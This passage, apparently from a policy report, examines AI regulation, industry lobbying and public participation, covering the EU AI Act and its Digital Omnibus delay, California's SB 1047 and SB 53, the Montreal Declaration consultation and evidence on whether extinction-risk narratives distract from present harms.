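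Employers who stayed silent gained from this. A company that published an audit could also cite it as proof of fairness, even if the tool did nothing useful. However, these findings don't show who made the law so narrow, and poor enforcement can have more ordinary causes than industry pressure, such as an agency that waits for complaints from people who don't know they have grounds to complain.

### Safety as a way around the law

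*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) extends the criticism to privacy and safety techniques. The paper uses a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote their code to reduce the burden of copyright law. A company can avoid an existing rule by designing its product so that the rule doesn't apply or is hard to enforce. Wu thought companies changed future rules mainly by lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that they can also do this with technology.

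Their clearest case of avoidance is a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard. The companies used an encryption method that lets two parties compare lists and learn only what they need from the overlap. Google could find out whether people who had seen an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said the encryption stopped both companies from viewing personally identifiable information. The method did protect privacy, but it also made it possible to track shoppers in a way that privacy law might otherwise have obstructed.

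Federated learning is another example. A company trains a model in pieces on users' own devices and collects only the results, not the users' data. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that such techniques would make it difficult to meet the data requirements in the draft AI Act or to give regulators direct access to datasets. It wanted the law to prioritize the privacy techniques. The final Act doesn't explicitly exempt them.

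Companies can also train models on synthetic data, which may escape rules on consent and copyright because a computer generates it. Adobe said it had designed its image generator, Firefly, to avoid infringing copyright. Yet up to 14 per cent of Firefly's training data may have been AI-generated images, including some from Midjourney, a model trained on real pictures.

The best example of changing future rules is evaluations, the tests that developers use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. In their voluntary safety policies, companies promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level, and they describe the tests as rigorous, but in arguments about legislation they emphasize that the science is young. In 2023 OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" and asked the government to help develop them. In 2024 Anthropic wrote about a California bill, SB 1047, that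 this early stage "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which the tests are good enough to support a voluntary promise but never quite good enough to support a law, and research to improve them becomes a reason to wait.

The companies can fairly reply that a test may be good enough to justify caution but not to decide whether somebody has broken the law, and that a company can correct its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a company that relies on this reply should say how good the tests would have to become before it would accept binding rules, because otherwise it could keep making the same argument however much the tests improved.

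Yew and Judge make similar points about open-source models, for which Google requested an exemption from the AI Act. The final Act contains one, though it doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited uses. Yew and Judge also discuss automated alignment techniques, in which AI systems help train other AI systems to behave well. These methods can draw attention away from the people who label data and test models, often under contract, and can make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong. An archive unit of the European Parliament wrote that one of these methods, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, "ensures" that a system follows its rules, though no training method can guarantee this.

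Yew and Judge say that the techniques may work and that companies may be describing them honestly. They demonstrate a possible second use. In several cases they show a company arguing for a favourable rule, and in the open-source case the company got roughly what it wanted. They don't show that its request caused that outcome or that the public was worse off. The public can benefit too, since encryption that keeps a regulator out of private messages also keeps thieves out.

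### Deskilling and dependence

Even people who agree that safety matters can disagree about which dangers count. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched conference papers and found hardly any on cognition and mental health. They also review the evidence that AI can damage both. In one study, doctors who regularly used an AI aid in colonoscopies became substantially worse at the examination. In a trial of almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group consultants learning data science, those with an AI assistant did better at the tasks but worse on technical questions about their new skills, and had more confidence in the AI.

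The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialized less with people and were more emotionally dependent on it. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it made them lonely. OpenAI, a leading developer, helped to investigate a risk that its industry supposedly ignores.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest a commercial reason for the neglect. A model that insults fewer people is easier to sell, so developers gain from reducing bias. To reduce dependence, they want assistants to make users think for themselves and sometimes encourage them to stop using them, but they see no economic incentive for companies to do this. They also point out that companies work on discrimination and illegal content partly because the law requires it. If so, a narrow regulatory agenda may lead to a narrow research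 agenda, as well as the other way round.

Their count covers only titles and abstracts, and it would miss a doctor's study of colonoscopies, which would appear in a medical journal. However, they found a similar pattern at FAccT, a conference that welcomes critics of the industry. The count also excludes economic and environmental risks, so it doesn't measure how much attention researchers give to jobs or energy.

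### Who decides what is high-risk?

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses as unacceptable, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems and much lighter ones on the rest. It has a separate category for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the courts and elections. Every entry is plausible, but the Commission, Parliament and member states negotiated the list rather than deriving it from a formula. A system is either on the list or not, and nobody has to estimate the size of its risk. The Commission may add a system if its risk at least equals that of systems already listed, but the Act has no method for comparing, say, an unfair exam grade with a wrongly refused asylum claim.

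Engineers can at least estimate the chance of a nuclear reactor accident before politicians decide whether to accept it, although the two steps were never as separate as the experts liked to think. The AI Act deals largely with harm to fundamental rights, which conflict with one another, so courts have to weigh them case by case. Deciding that a system threatens rights seriously enough to belong in a particular "risk class" is therefore itself a political judgement, even though the term makes it sound like a measurement.

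One purpose given in the opening of the Act is also "to promote the uptake of human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Europeans may well want this, but it means that the law assumes more AI is desirable and is designed to make people trust it. For many people judged by high-risk systems, trust makes little practical difference. For example, an employee whose employer scores her with software usually can't refuse.

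The categories are political, but that isn't a fault. Somebody has to decide that exams deserve more protection than spam filters, and elected legislators are better placed to do so than most. The bans are also an exception to instrumental framing, because they apply however well a system performs. The later choices are more worrying, because the standards bodies that fill in the detail know more about product safety than about fundamental rights. When they give one value priority over another, few people will notice, and the decision may be hard to undo once companies have built their products around it.

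### The case for safety and fairness rules

Many AI companies fight safety rules, which they would have no reason to do if safety were a harmless topic that kept regulators busy. SB 1047 would have required documentation and reviews only from the largest AI companies, and only for a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticises the US government for letting industry-centred expertise lead its work on AI safety, but it also describes how large parts of the industry fought even this limited bill as hard as they could.

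Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that the two camps have a common opponent in the big technology companies. It reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has called both "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" the enemy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies and governments now argue that countries must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. People who benefited from a debate about safety would be unlikely to try so hard to end it, though some companies may gain from the debate while others lose.

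Work on fairness also began largely as criticism of the industry and its products. Green recalls that in 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Books on biased algorithms in child welfare, online search and hiring reached a wide audience, and scholars of technology and society had been making similar arguments for years. Companies joined a debate that their critics had started, though Ochigame may be right about what they did with the subject once it became popular. Green concludes that the real dispute is over who gets to define ethics, which implies that the critics can still win it.

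Severe harm is a public matter too. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI with human-level intelligence would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If that figure is even roughly right, governments have to deal with the danger, no matter who else benefits. This worry isn't necessarily a means to some other end, either. Martin argued that warnings of catastrophe can hide the economic system that drives AI, and they sometimes do. But a person who thinks a machine might kill everyone has good reason to ask whether anyone should build it, a question that Prietl couldn't find in the ethics guidelines.

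### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* responds by defending existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as a serious topic. Neither side had much evidence about how talk of existential risk affects an audience.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in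 the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later versions, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

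In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms.

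This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes readers forget about bias or jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can rate two worries highly at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The participants had also read only a few headlines before answering, rather than a year's worth.

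There is little evidence on those agendas. For research, Chalkidis and Søgaard's figures allow a rough check. Safety papers at leading AI conferences rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, yet false information and discrimination remained the main topics, well ahead of malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons. So the growth of safety research doesn't seem to have displaced work on bias. The evidence on legislatures is mostly anecdotal. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. A much better test would be to count hearings, bills and news stories on each kind of harm before and after the extinction warnings of 2023.

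### Who gains?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that extinction stories caused the rush of investment in AI, even if they make the industry's products sound powerful. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have both attracted investors and alarmed people. The paper does concede that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

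Companies might still benefit from which AI risks the public discusses. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. It found that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, whereas campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If this is right, a company that wanted to avoid such pressure would prefer the public to discuss a distant catastrophe rather than next year's redundancies. None of these studies has shown a company acting on that motive, though.

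A gain for industry need not be a loss for everyone else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the company that creates a general-purpose AI system, for the specialist firms that adapt it, or for both. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialists can make the product less safe. Suitable standards for both make it safer and better than it would be without regulation, because each party can rely on the other to do its share. The model is abstract and doesn't deal with hiring software specifically, but it gives a reason to look at where a law places its duties. New York placed the duties on the employers who use the tools, which is convenient for the companies that make the tools.

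## Does the public have a real say in AI policy?

If officials, companies and researchers leave issues out of the debate about AI, one remedy is to ask the public. Universities, governments and AI companies have all tried this. Whether it gives the public a say depends on who chooses the questions and what happens to the answers.

### The ladder of participation

A well-known way to judge such exercises comes from American city planning in the 1960s. Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) compared participation to spinach because "no one is against it in principle". She defined participation as a redistribution of power and ranked its forms by how much power citizens have over the result.

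| Rung | What citizens get | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full management of a programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the seats where decisions are made | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | The power to negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A right to advise, while officials still decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give their opinions | Tokenism |
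| 3. Informing | Information, usually with no way to reply | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Sessions meant to "cure" them | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on committees that exist to win their support | Non-participation |

Tokenism covers the middle of the ladder, where people hear and are heard but nobody has to act on what they say. One of Arnstein's examples is a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half Black and half white, yet the city proposed four playgrounds for the white part and two for the Black part. When Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land and costs per square foot. Most residents didn't understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Arnstein accepts that informing and consulting people can be legitimate first steps, but considers them a sham when officials stop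 there.

She also distrusted opinion surveys. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they most wanted playgrounds, but most of them didn't know what else they could have asked for. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds much lower.

This example also shows that the ladder ranks people's power over a decision but misses their power over which options are considered. A committee of mothers could have had complete control over the playgrounds without ever hearing of the insurance. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought real life might have 150 rungs. She also admitted that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

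### Participation washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) made a similar complaint about machine learning in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warned of "participation-washing", in which an organization involves people for show or for its own benefit and gives them little in return. They saw precedents in international development, where agencies used participation to overcome local resistance, and in cities that require a public workshop before they approve a building project. The experts who hold the workshop may then ignore it.

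Sloane and colleagues argue that people already take part in AI through their work, mostly without being asked. Someone who picks out the traffic lights in a set of photographs to get into a website may be labelling data for a company. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who agree. They also want short consultations to suit the place and the people in it. They would prefer long partnerships in which both sides benefit, but they doubt that a company can manage this, because it makes money by selling the same product everywhere. Suppose nurses at one hospital help to design a scheduling tool. The company then sells the same tool to two hundred other hospitals, and consulting the nurses there too would use up much of the profit.

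The argument about scale is good and doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Counting clicks as participation is less helpful. A driver whose phone sends data to a traffic map gets no say in any decision, and paying her would make the arrangement fairer but wouldn't change that. The paper also relies on examples and doesn't measure how common the practice is. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) addresses the more practical question of how the "brokers" who run participatory projects handle differences in power between data scientists and everyone else.

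### What happened in Montreal

The Montréal Declaration, which Martin dismissed as a discourse of legitimation, is a useful test because its organizers tried hard to avoid tokenism and described their methods at length in *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018). Dilhac, a philosopher, and Abrassart, a professor of design, directed the consultation together.

The University of Montréal launched the project with Quebec's public research funds on 3 November 2017, at the end of a two-day forum of experts. The public started from a preliminary declaration that a committee of nine had already written, based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Four of the nine, including Yoshua Bengio, belonged to Mila or IVADO, another Montreal research centre for AI.

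Between February and October 2018, more than 500 people, including experts, officials and people from industry as well as ordinary citizens, attended about fifteen workshops and round tables. Others filled in an online questionnaire or sent written submissions. The organizers recruited through university networks, their partners' websites and social media, but the libraries that hosted many of the sessions recruited most effectively. Recruiting this way finds interested people but is unlikely to produce a cross-section of Quebec. Men and women came in nearly equal numbers, but a large majority of participants were aged 19 to 34 and had studied beyond secondary school. The published count by sex adds up to only 227 people, so this profile may leave out half of those who took part.

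A typical session started with a short story set in 2025. Participants picked out the ethical problems it raised, proposed measures for 2018–2020 and wrote the front page of an imaginary 2020 newspaper announcing one of the measures. In one story, Montreal has fenced off fast lanes for driverless cars. Cyclists protest by throwing themselves in front of the cars, which are set to protect people outside the vehicle. A man secretly changes the setting on his wife's car to protect her instead, and the car badly injures a protester.

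Eight citizens discussed this story for three hours in a public library. They chose to talk about hacking, the risk that poorer districts would get worse routes, and the loss of freedom to move around spontaneously, rather than who was to blame for the crash. They proposed training, open city planning and a committee to deal with accidents and injustices, and insisted that the committee must have the power to decide. But the headline on the front page they wrote was about a training course in public libraries, which included how to get involved in the city's committee.

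Dilhac and Abrassart say that studies of driverless cars often discuss safety, responsibility and privacy, and much less often justice and autonomy, so these eight people broadened the debate. But in their story, the cars were already on the road. The other stories also began with AI in use or on its way, and in one of them a logistics company has to adopt AI on a massive scale to stay competitive. The participants could suggest almost any safeguard, but nobody asked them to choose between a future with these systems and one without them.

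The organizers report that some people raised the question anyway, asking whether writing ethical principles for AI amounted to endorsing it and why they didn't put their energy into criticizing it. Dilhac and Abrassart call these fair questions. They reply that criticism alone will neither stop innovation nor change its direction, and they ask the objectors not to undermine the effort to guide it. Elsewhere in the same report they come much closer to what Beck meant by reflection. They find "something tragic" ("quelque chose de tragique") in calculating means to avoid thinking about ends. They also describe a medical chatbot called Melody and say that society has to ask whether to build such machines at all or to train more doctors. It is a pity that they didn't build a workshop around that choice.

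### Who wrote the final text?

The consultation changed the Declaration, whose seven values became ten principles in December 2018. Participants had asked for principles on the environment and prudence, and the final text includes both. They also wanted to divide justice into social equity and protection from discrimination, and the final text has separate principles for equity and inclusion. They suggested another principle, that people should be able to understand and challenge a machine's decision. The final text has no separate principle for this but covers much of it under democratic participation.

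Expert committees analysed the workshop results and wrote the recommendations. The organizers say that the committees stayed faithful to the participants' proposals, but also that the Declaration is not a simple record of what people said. On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation or perhaps placation, because the participants only advised those who made the decisions.

The ladder makes the outcome look better than it was, however, because the Declaration bound nobody. Writing every word of it would have put the citizens near the top of the ladder, but any company could still have ignored the document. Every workshop table had agreed on three priorities: legislation, training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI. Most participants also wanted to prevent monopolies. They asked for laws but got only principles and recommendations that a government was free to take up or not, because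 the university had no power to give them anything more.

The project also relied more on specialists over time. Déclaration de Montréal's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* describes a workshop in Paris that October with 26 participants. The table on democracy was made up of seven researchers, experts and students. The other autumn activities were a discussion with a coalition of cultural organizations and an exercise in which graduate students drafted policy briefs.

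The law professor Jennifer Raso is much more critical of the consultation than its organizers are. Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, calls it "distinctly opaque". She could not find out exactly who took part, what information the organizers received or how far participants could dissent. The team had computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers, but she found no experts from race studies, disability studies or science and technology studies, fields that have long criticized technology. She suspects that the team avoided conflict through its choice of members.

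The record is fuller than she suggests. The organizers published the timetable, the stories and detailed accounts of two discussions, and their report has a section on participants and working teams. They also reported objections to the whole project. But they chose the two discussions and presented them as highlights, so a reader can't tell whether other tables wanted to ban something and gave up.

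Raso also objects to setting everything in the future. Facial recognition, border controls and risk scores were already harming people in 2018, and participants could have examined real cases. The organizers reasonably wanted to anticipate disputes while there was still time to influence them, and their stories did include a preventive arrest and an algorithm that predicts reoffending. But Sylvia, the offender in the algorithm story, was a fictional hacker who had tampered with her partner's smart fridge. A real defendant scored by the COMPAS algorithm could have told participants things the organizers hadn't thought of.

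According to Raso, the office of Quebec's chief scientist promoted the Declaration and relied on it, and Canadians still refer to it in discussions of AI ethics. She contrasts it with the codes of engineers and lawyers, which are just as vague but are backed by licences, complaints procedures and penalties. The Declaration clearly influenced how people talk about AI. Showing that the public had a say in policy would require finding a government or company decision that would have gone differently without the workshops.

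### When a company asks

An AI company can act on the public's answers without waiting for a legislature. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winning teams' projects included video deliberation platforms and ways for the public to audit models. According to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*, many of the teams found that opinions could change from one day to the next. They also had trouble reaching people across digital and cultural divides and finding agreement between polarized groups.

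The grants paid for methods, so they gave the public no decision to make. OpenAI came closer to giving it one with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The company then surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with it and that the company changed the text in response to some of the disagreements.

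This survey led to changes in a document that OpenAI uses to train and evaluate its models. Most consultations have no such demonstrable effect. But the survey did not bind OpenAI, which wrote the original text, chose the subject and decided which changes to accept. Revising the Spec also doesn't guarantee that the models will change. When OpenAI published an earlier version, it said its models followed the Spec much better than before but still had significant room for improvement.

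The high level of agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI may simply have written a sensible document. But Arnstein's mothers also answered sincerely when asked about playgrounds, and OpenAI's survey asked only how its models should behave. It didn't ask whether the company should release them more slowly or who should own them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. That is a lot to expect from a survey when OpenAI can reject any answer. A company could make a stronger claim if it promised in advance either to adopt any change supported by, say, two-thirds of a representative panel or to publish its reasons for refusing.

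### Europe's democratic deficit

Voters can remove a government, which they cannot do to a university or a company. Unver, of the University of Hertfordshire, nevertheless argued in 2026 that European AI policy has a democratic deficit. Political theorists distinguish between "input legitimacy", which depends on who takes part in a decision, and "output legitimacy", which depends on whether the results are good. In his view, the AI Act does more for output legitimacy than for input legitimacy.

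His argument concerns what happens after the Act is passed. If a company follows the official technical standards for a high-risk system, the Act presumes that the system complies. Civil society groups may join the committees that write these standards, but they need money and technical knowledge to contribute usefully. For systems that are not high-risk, companies can adopt voluntary codes of conduct and choose which parts to apply. The Act also provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

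Sandboxes could give the public a chance to learn about a system and object to it before it goes on sale. In practice, Unver writes, they usually involve selected firms, regulators and experts. He cites British and American trials of driverless cars on public roads, where industry and regulators largely set the terms. Local residents and road users had little meaningful input, even though the cars were on their streets. The eight people in the Montreal library had plenty to say about driverless cars but no power over any.

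Unver relies on the Act's text and on other scholars' work, and he doesn't count who sits on the committees or show that broader membership would have produced different standards. An elected parliament also passed the Act, so the public had an indirect say in what it prohibits. The United States has a similar problem, since public comments to its agencies are only consultation in Arnstein's sense because the agencies can reject them. His case is strongest where a standard settles a matter of values, such as how much unfairness to accept in return for accuracy. He would reserve places for public-interest representatives on the committees and add citizens' panels to the sandboxes.

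### Do ordinary people know enough, and who chose them?

Dilhac and Abrassart think groups of non-experts can handle complex questions under four conditions: a diverse membership, reliable information beforehand, moderation, and many small meetings instead of one large one. Many officials would object that lay people don't understand AI well enough to make good rules for it. Dilhac and Abrassart take this objection seriously, along with the fear that demagogues will exploit popular prejudice.

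They support this with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each member of a group independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. A majority of 11 such people will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance, larger groups do worse, and a majority of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

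Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that people who discuss a question are no longer independent. They answer that good information and discussion raise each person's chance above one half, and that holding many separate meetings makes up for the small size of each group. But if every group hears the same introduction and reads stories by the same writers, all of them may make the same mistake, and more workshops will do little to correct it. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, and whether to give up some privacy for better medical treatment isn't one. Here the organizers have a simpler and better argument. Such a choice favours some people's interests over others', and expertise in computing doesn't entitle anyone to make it for everybody else.

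Moderation also gives the organizers a good deal of power. Groups do tend to become more extreme as they talk, and Dilhac and Abrassart give the example of a group that starts out wary of AI and ends up hostile to it, but they don't mention that an enthusiastic group could become even more enthusiastic. Ethicists were also supposed to tell participants which of their arguments were known to be mistaken or biased. That helps when someone has misunderstood how an algorithm works, but it is riskier when people disagree about what counts as a good reason, as the farm workers found with the herbicide committee.

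Some evidence suggests that lay people contribute things experts miss. Teenagers and pensioners met at the Maison d'Haïti in Montreal to discuss a smart refrigerator that nudges a family towards healthier food. They talked about cooking as a way of showing love and as a social skill, which had not come up in any other kind of session on the same story. However, both this example and the library discussion come from the organizers, who had reason to pick their best sessions. A fairer test would give the same story to a group of engineers and a group of library users, then ask outside judges to compare the results without knowing which group wrote which.

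The objection about mandate is harder to answer. The organizers wanted their recommendations to have strong democratic legitimacy, but nobody elected the 500 participants, who were younger and better educated than the people they were meant to represent. Choosing members by lot would produce a more typical group, though voters still couldn't remove it. Arnstein listed the difficulty of organizing "a representative and accountable citizens' group" among the obstacles to real participation. An unrepresentative panel that moves up her ladder gains power at the expense of everyone outside it, including people who voted for the government it overrules.

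A panel has no mandate from the public, but neither do the experts on a standards committee or the executives who approve a Model Spec, so this is a poor reason to listen to them instead. It is a better reason to have the panel advise an elected body, which must then respond publicly and can lose votes over its response. Arnstein would have called that placation, but a legislature that had to explain to voters why it rejected a panel's proposal would find the panel much harder to ignore than a university's declaration or a company's survey.

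## What happened to AI laws when companies lobbied on them?

Companies have more reason to fight over a statute than over a survey or a declaration, because a statute binds them. Legislatures also publish successive drafts, so anyone can compare the text before and after a lobbying campaign. To prove capture, a critic still has to show that the industry's own efforts turned the law away from the public interest.

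No AI law has clearly met that standard, though New York's RAISE Act comes closest. Companies influenced the outcome in Europe and probably in California, but lost important fights in Congress and Illinois.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use. In 2022, OpenAI argued in a paper sent to the Commission that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. ChatGPT came out that November. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version with separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Their developers would have had to assess and reduce risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, among other things. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, then signed an open letter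 warning that Parliament's text would make Europe less competitive.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral, for which the former minister Cédric O lobbied, and the German developer Aleph Alpha both wanted lighter rules. But the final Act, agreed that December, kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, its developer must normally also test for "systemic risks", reduce them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

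The companies got some of what they wanted. General-purpose models did not become high-risk by default, and the heaviest duties fell on only a few of them. However, the French and German governments had their own reasons to protect a promising domestic company, and a law designed around uses would have fit general-purpose models badly even without lobbying. Parliament's text is also a poor measure of the public interest, because it was an opening position in a negotiation with the Commission and the member states. The case shows that companies influenced the law, but the survival of binding duties is evidence against capture.

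The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Meta and Google complained in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the law. Between drafts, the experts moved large-scale discrimination from the risks developers must always assess to a list of risks to consider. The final code of July 2025 requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

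One innocent explanation for the change is that discrimination in hiring or lending already came under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A company that wanted easy compliance also would not choose the four remaining risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, but Meta refused to sign it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

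The rules for high-risk systems depend on technical standards, and the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that systems for analysing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loans would not face the full rules until December 2027, instead of August 2026.

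The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The companies had asked for a two-year delay. The deadline for standalone high-risk systems moved back sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for those built into products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028.

The official explanation is that companies should have the standards and guidelines before they have to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes. This is a serious reason, because a small firm that makes exam software can hardly prove that its product is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But industry experts dominate the committees that write the standards, and if late standards lead to late rules, a company with people on those committees has little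 reason to hurry. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the work down on purpose, though minutes showing who objected to which drafts would help to settle whether anyone did.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the 2024 Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline until their makers significantly change the design. Each extra month therefore exempts more systems, and the job applicants and borrowers they score will have less protection for years.

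This is the European episode with the clearest sequence of request, refusal and reversal. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also added new prohibited categories of AI and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator. A critic would have to show that, without the lobbying, the Commission would have kept the 2026 deadline even with no standards to apply, which seems doubtful, and that this would have been better for the public.

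### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the risk of catastrophe from the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In August, OpenAI wrote to Wiener that regulating such models should be left to the federal government. Anthropic instead asked for amendments and got several. Legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and barred the attorney general from seeking penalties before a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. They then passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

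Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The two bills differ in nearly every duty that a company might find expensive.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus some expensive modifications | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
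| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
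| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's training computing cost, and 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Suppose a company spent $500 million on computing power for a model and then broke the rules in a way that injured someone. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million. Under SB 53, it is at most $1 million, a small sum for a company of that size.

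The differences between SB 1047 and SB 53 suggest what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which industry weakens the rules, more than the older kind, which keeps competitors out. Every duty in SB 1047 would have applied to a start-up that had spent $150 million on training, but most of those in SB 53 don't apply until the company's revenue passes $500 million.

Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing SB 1047 than the companies had given for opposing it. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. That objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and puts its main duties on fewer developers.

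Newsom's other argument, that rules should be based on evidence, is stronger. He asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended much of what SB 53 contains, including published safety information, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. He also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the weeks around the veto, so he did not oppose all regulation of the industry.

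Many people without a stake in an AI company had also asked for the veto. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, and some academics feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. So it is very difficult to tell whether Newsom would have vetoed it without the companies' lobbying.

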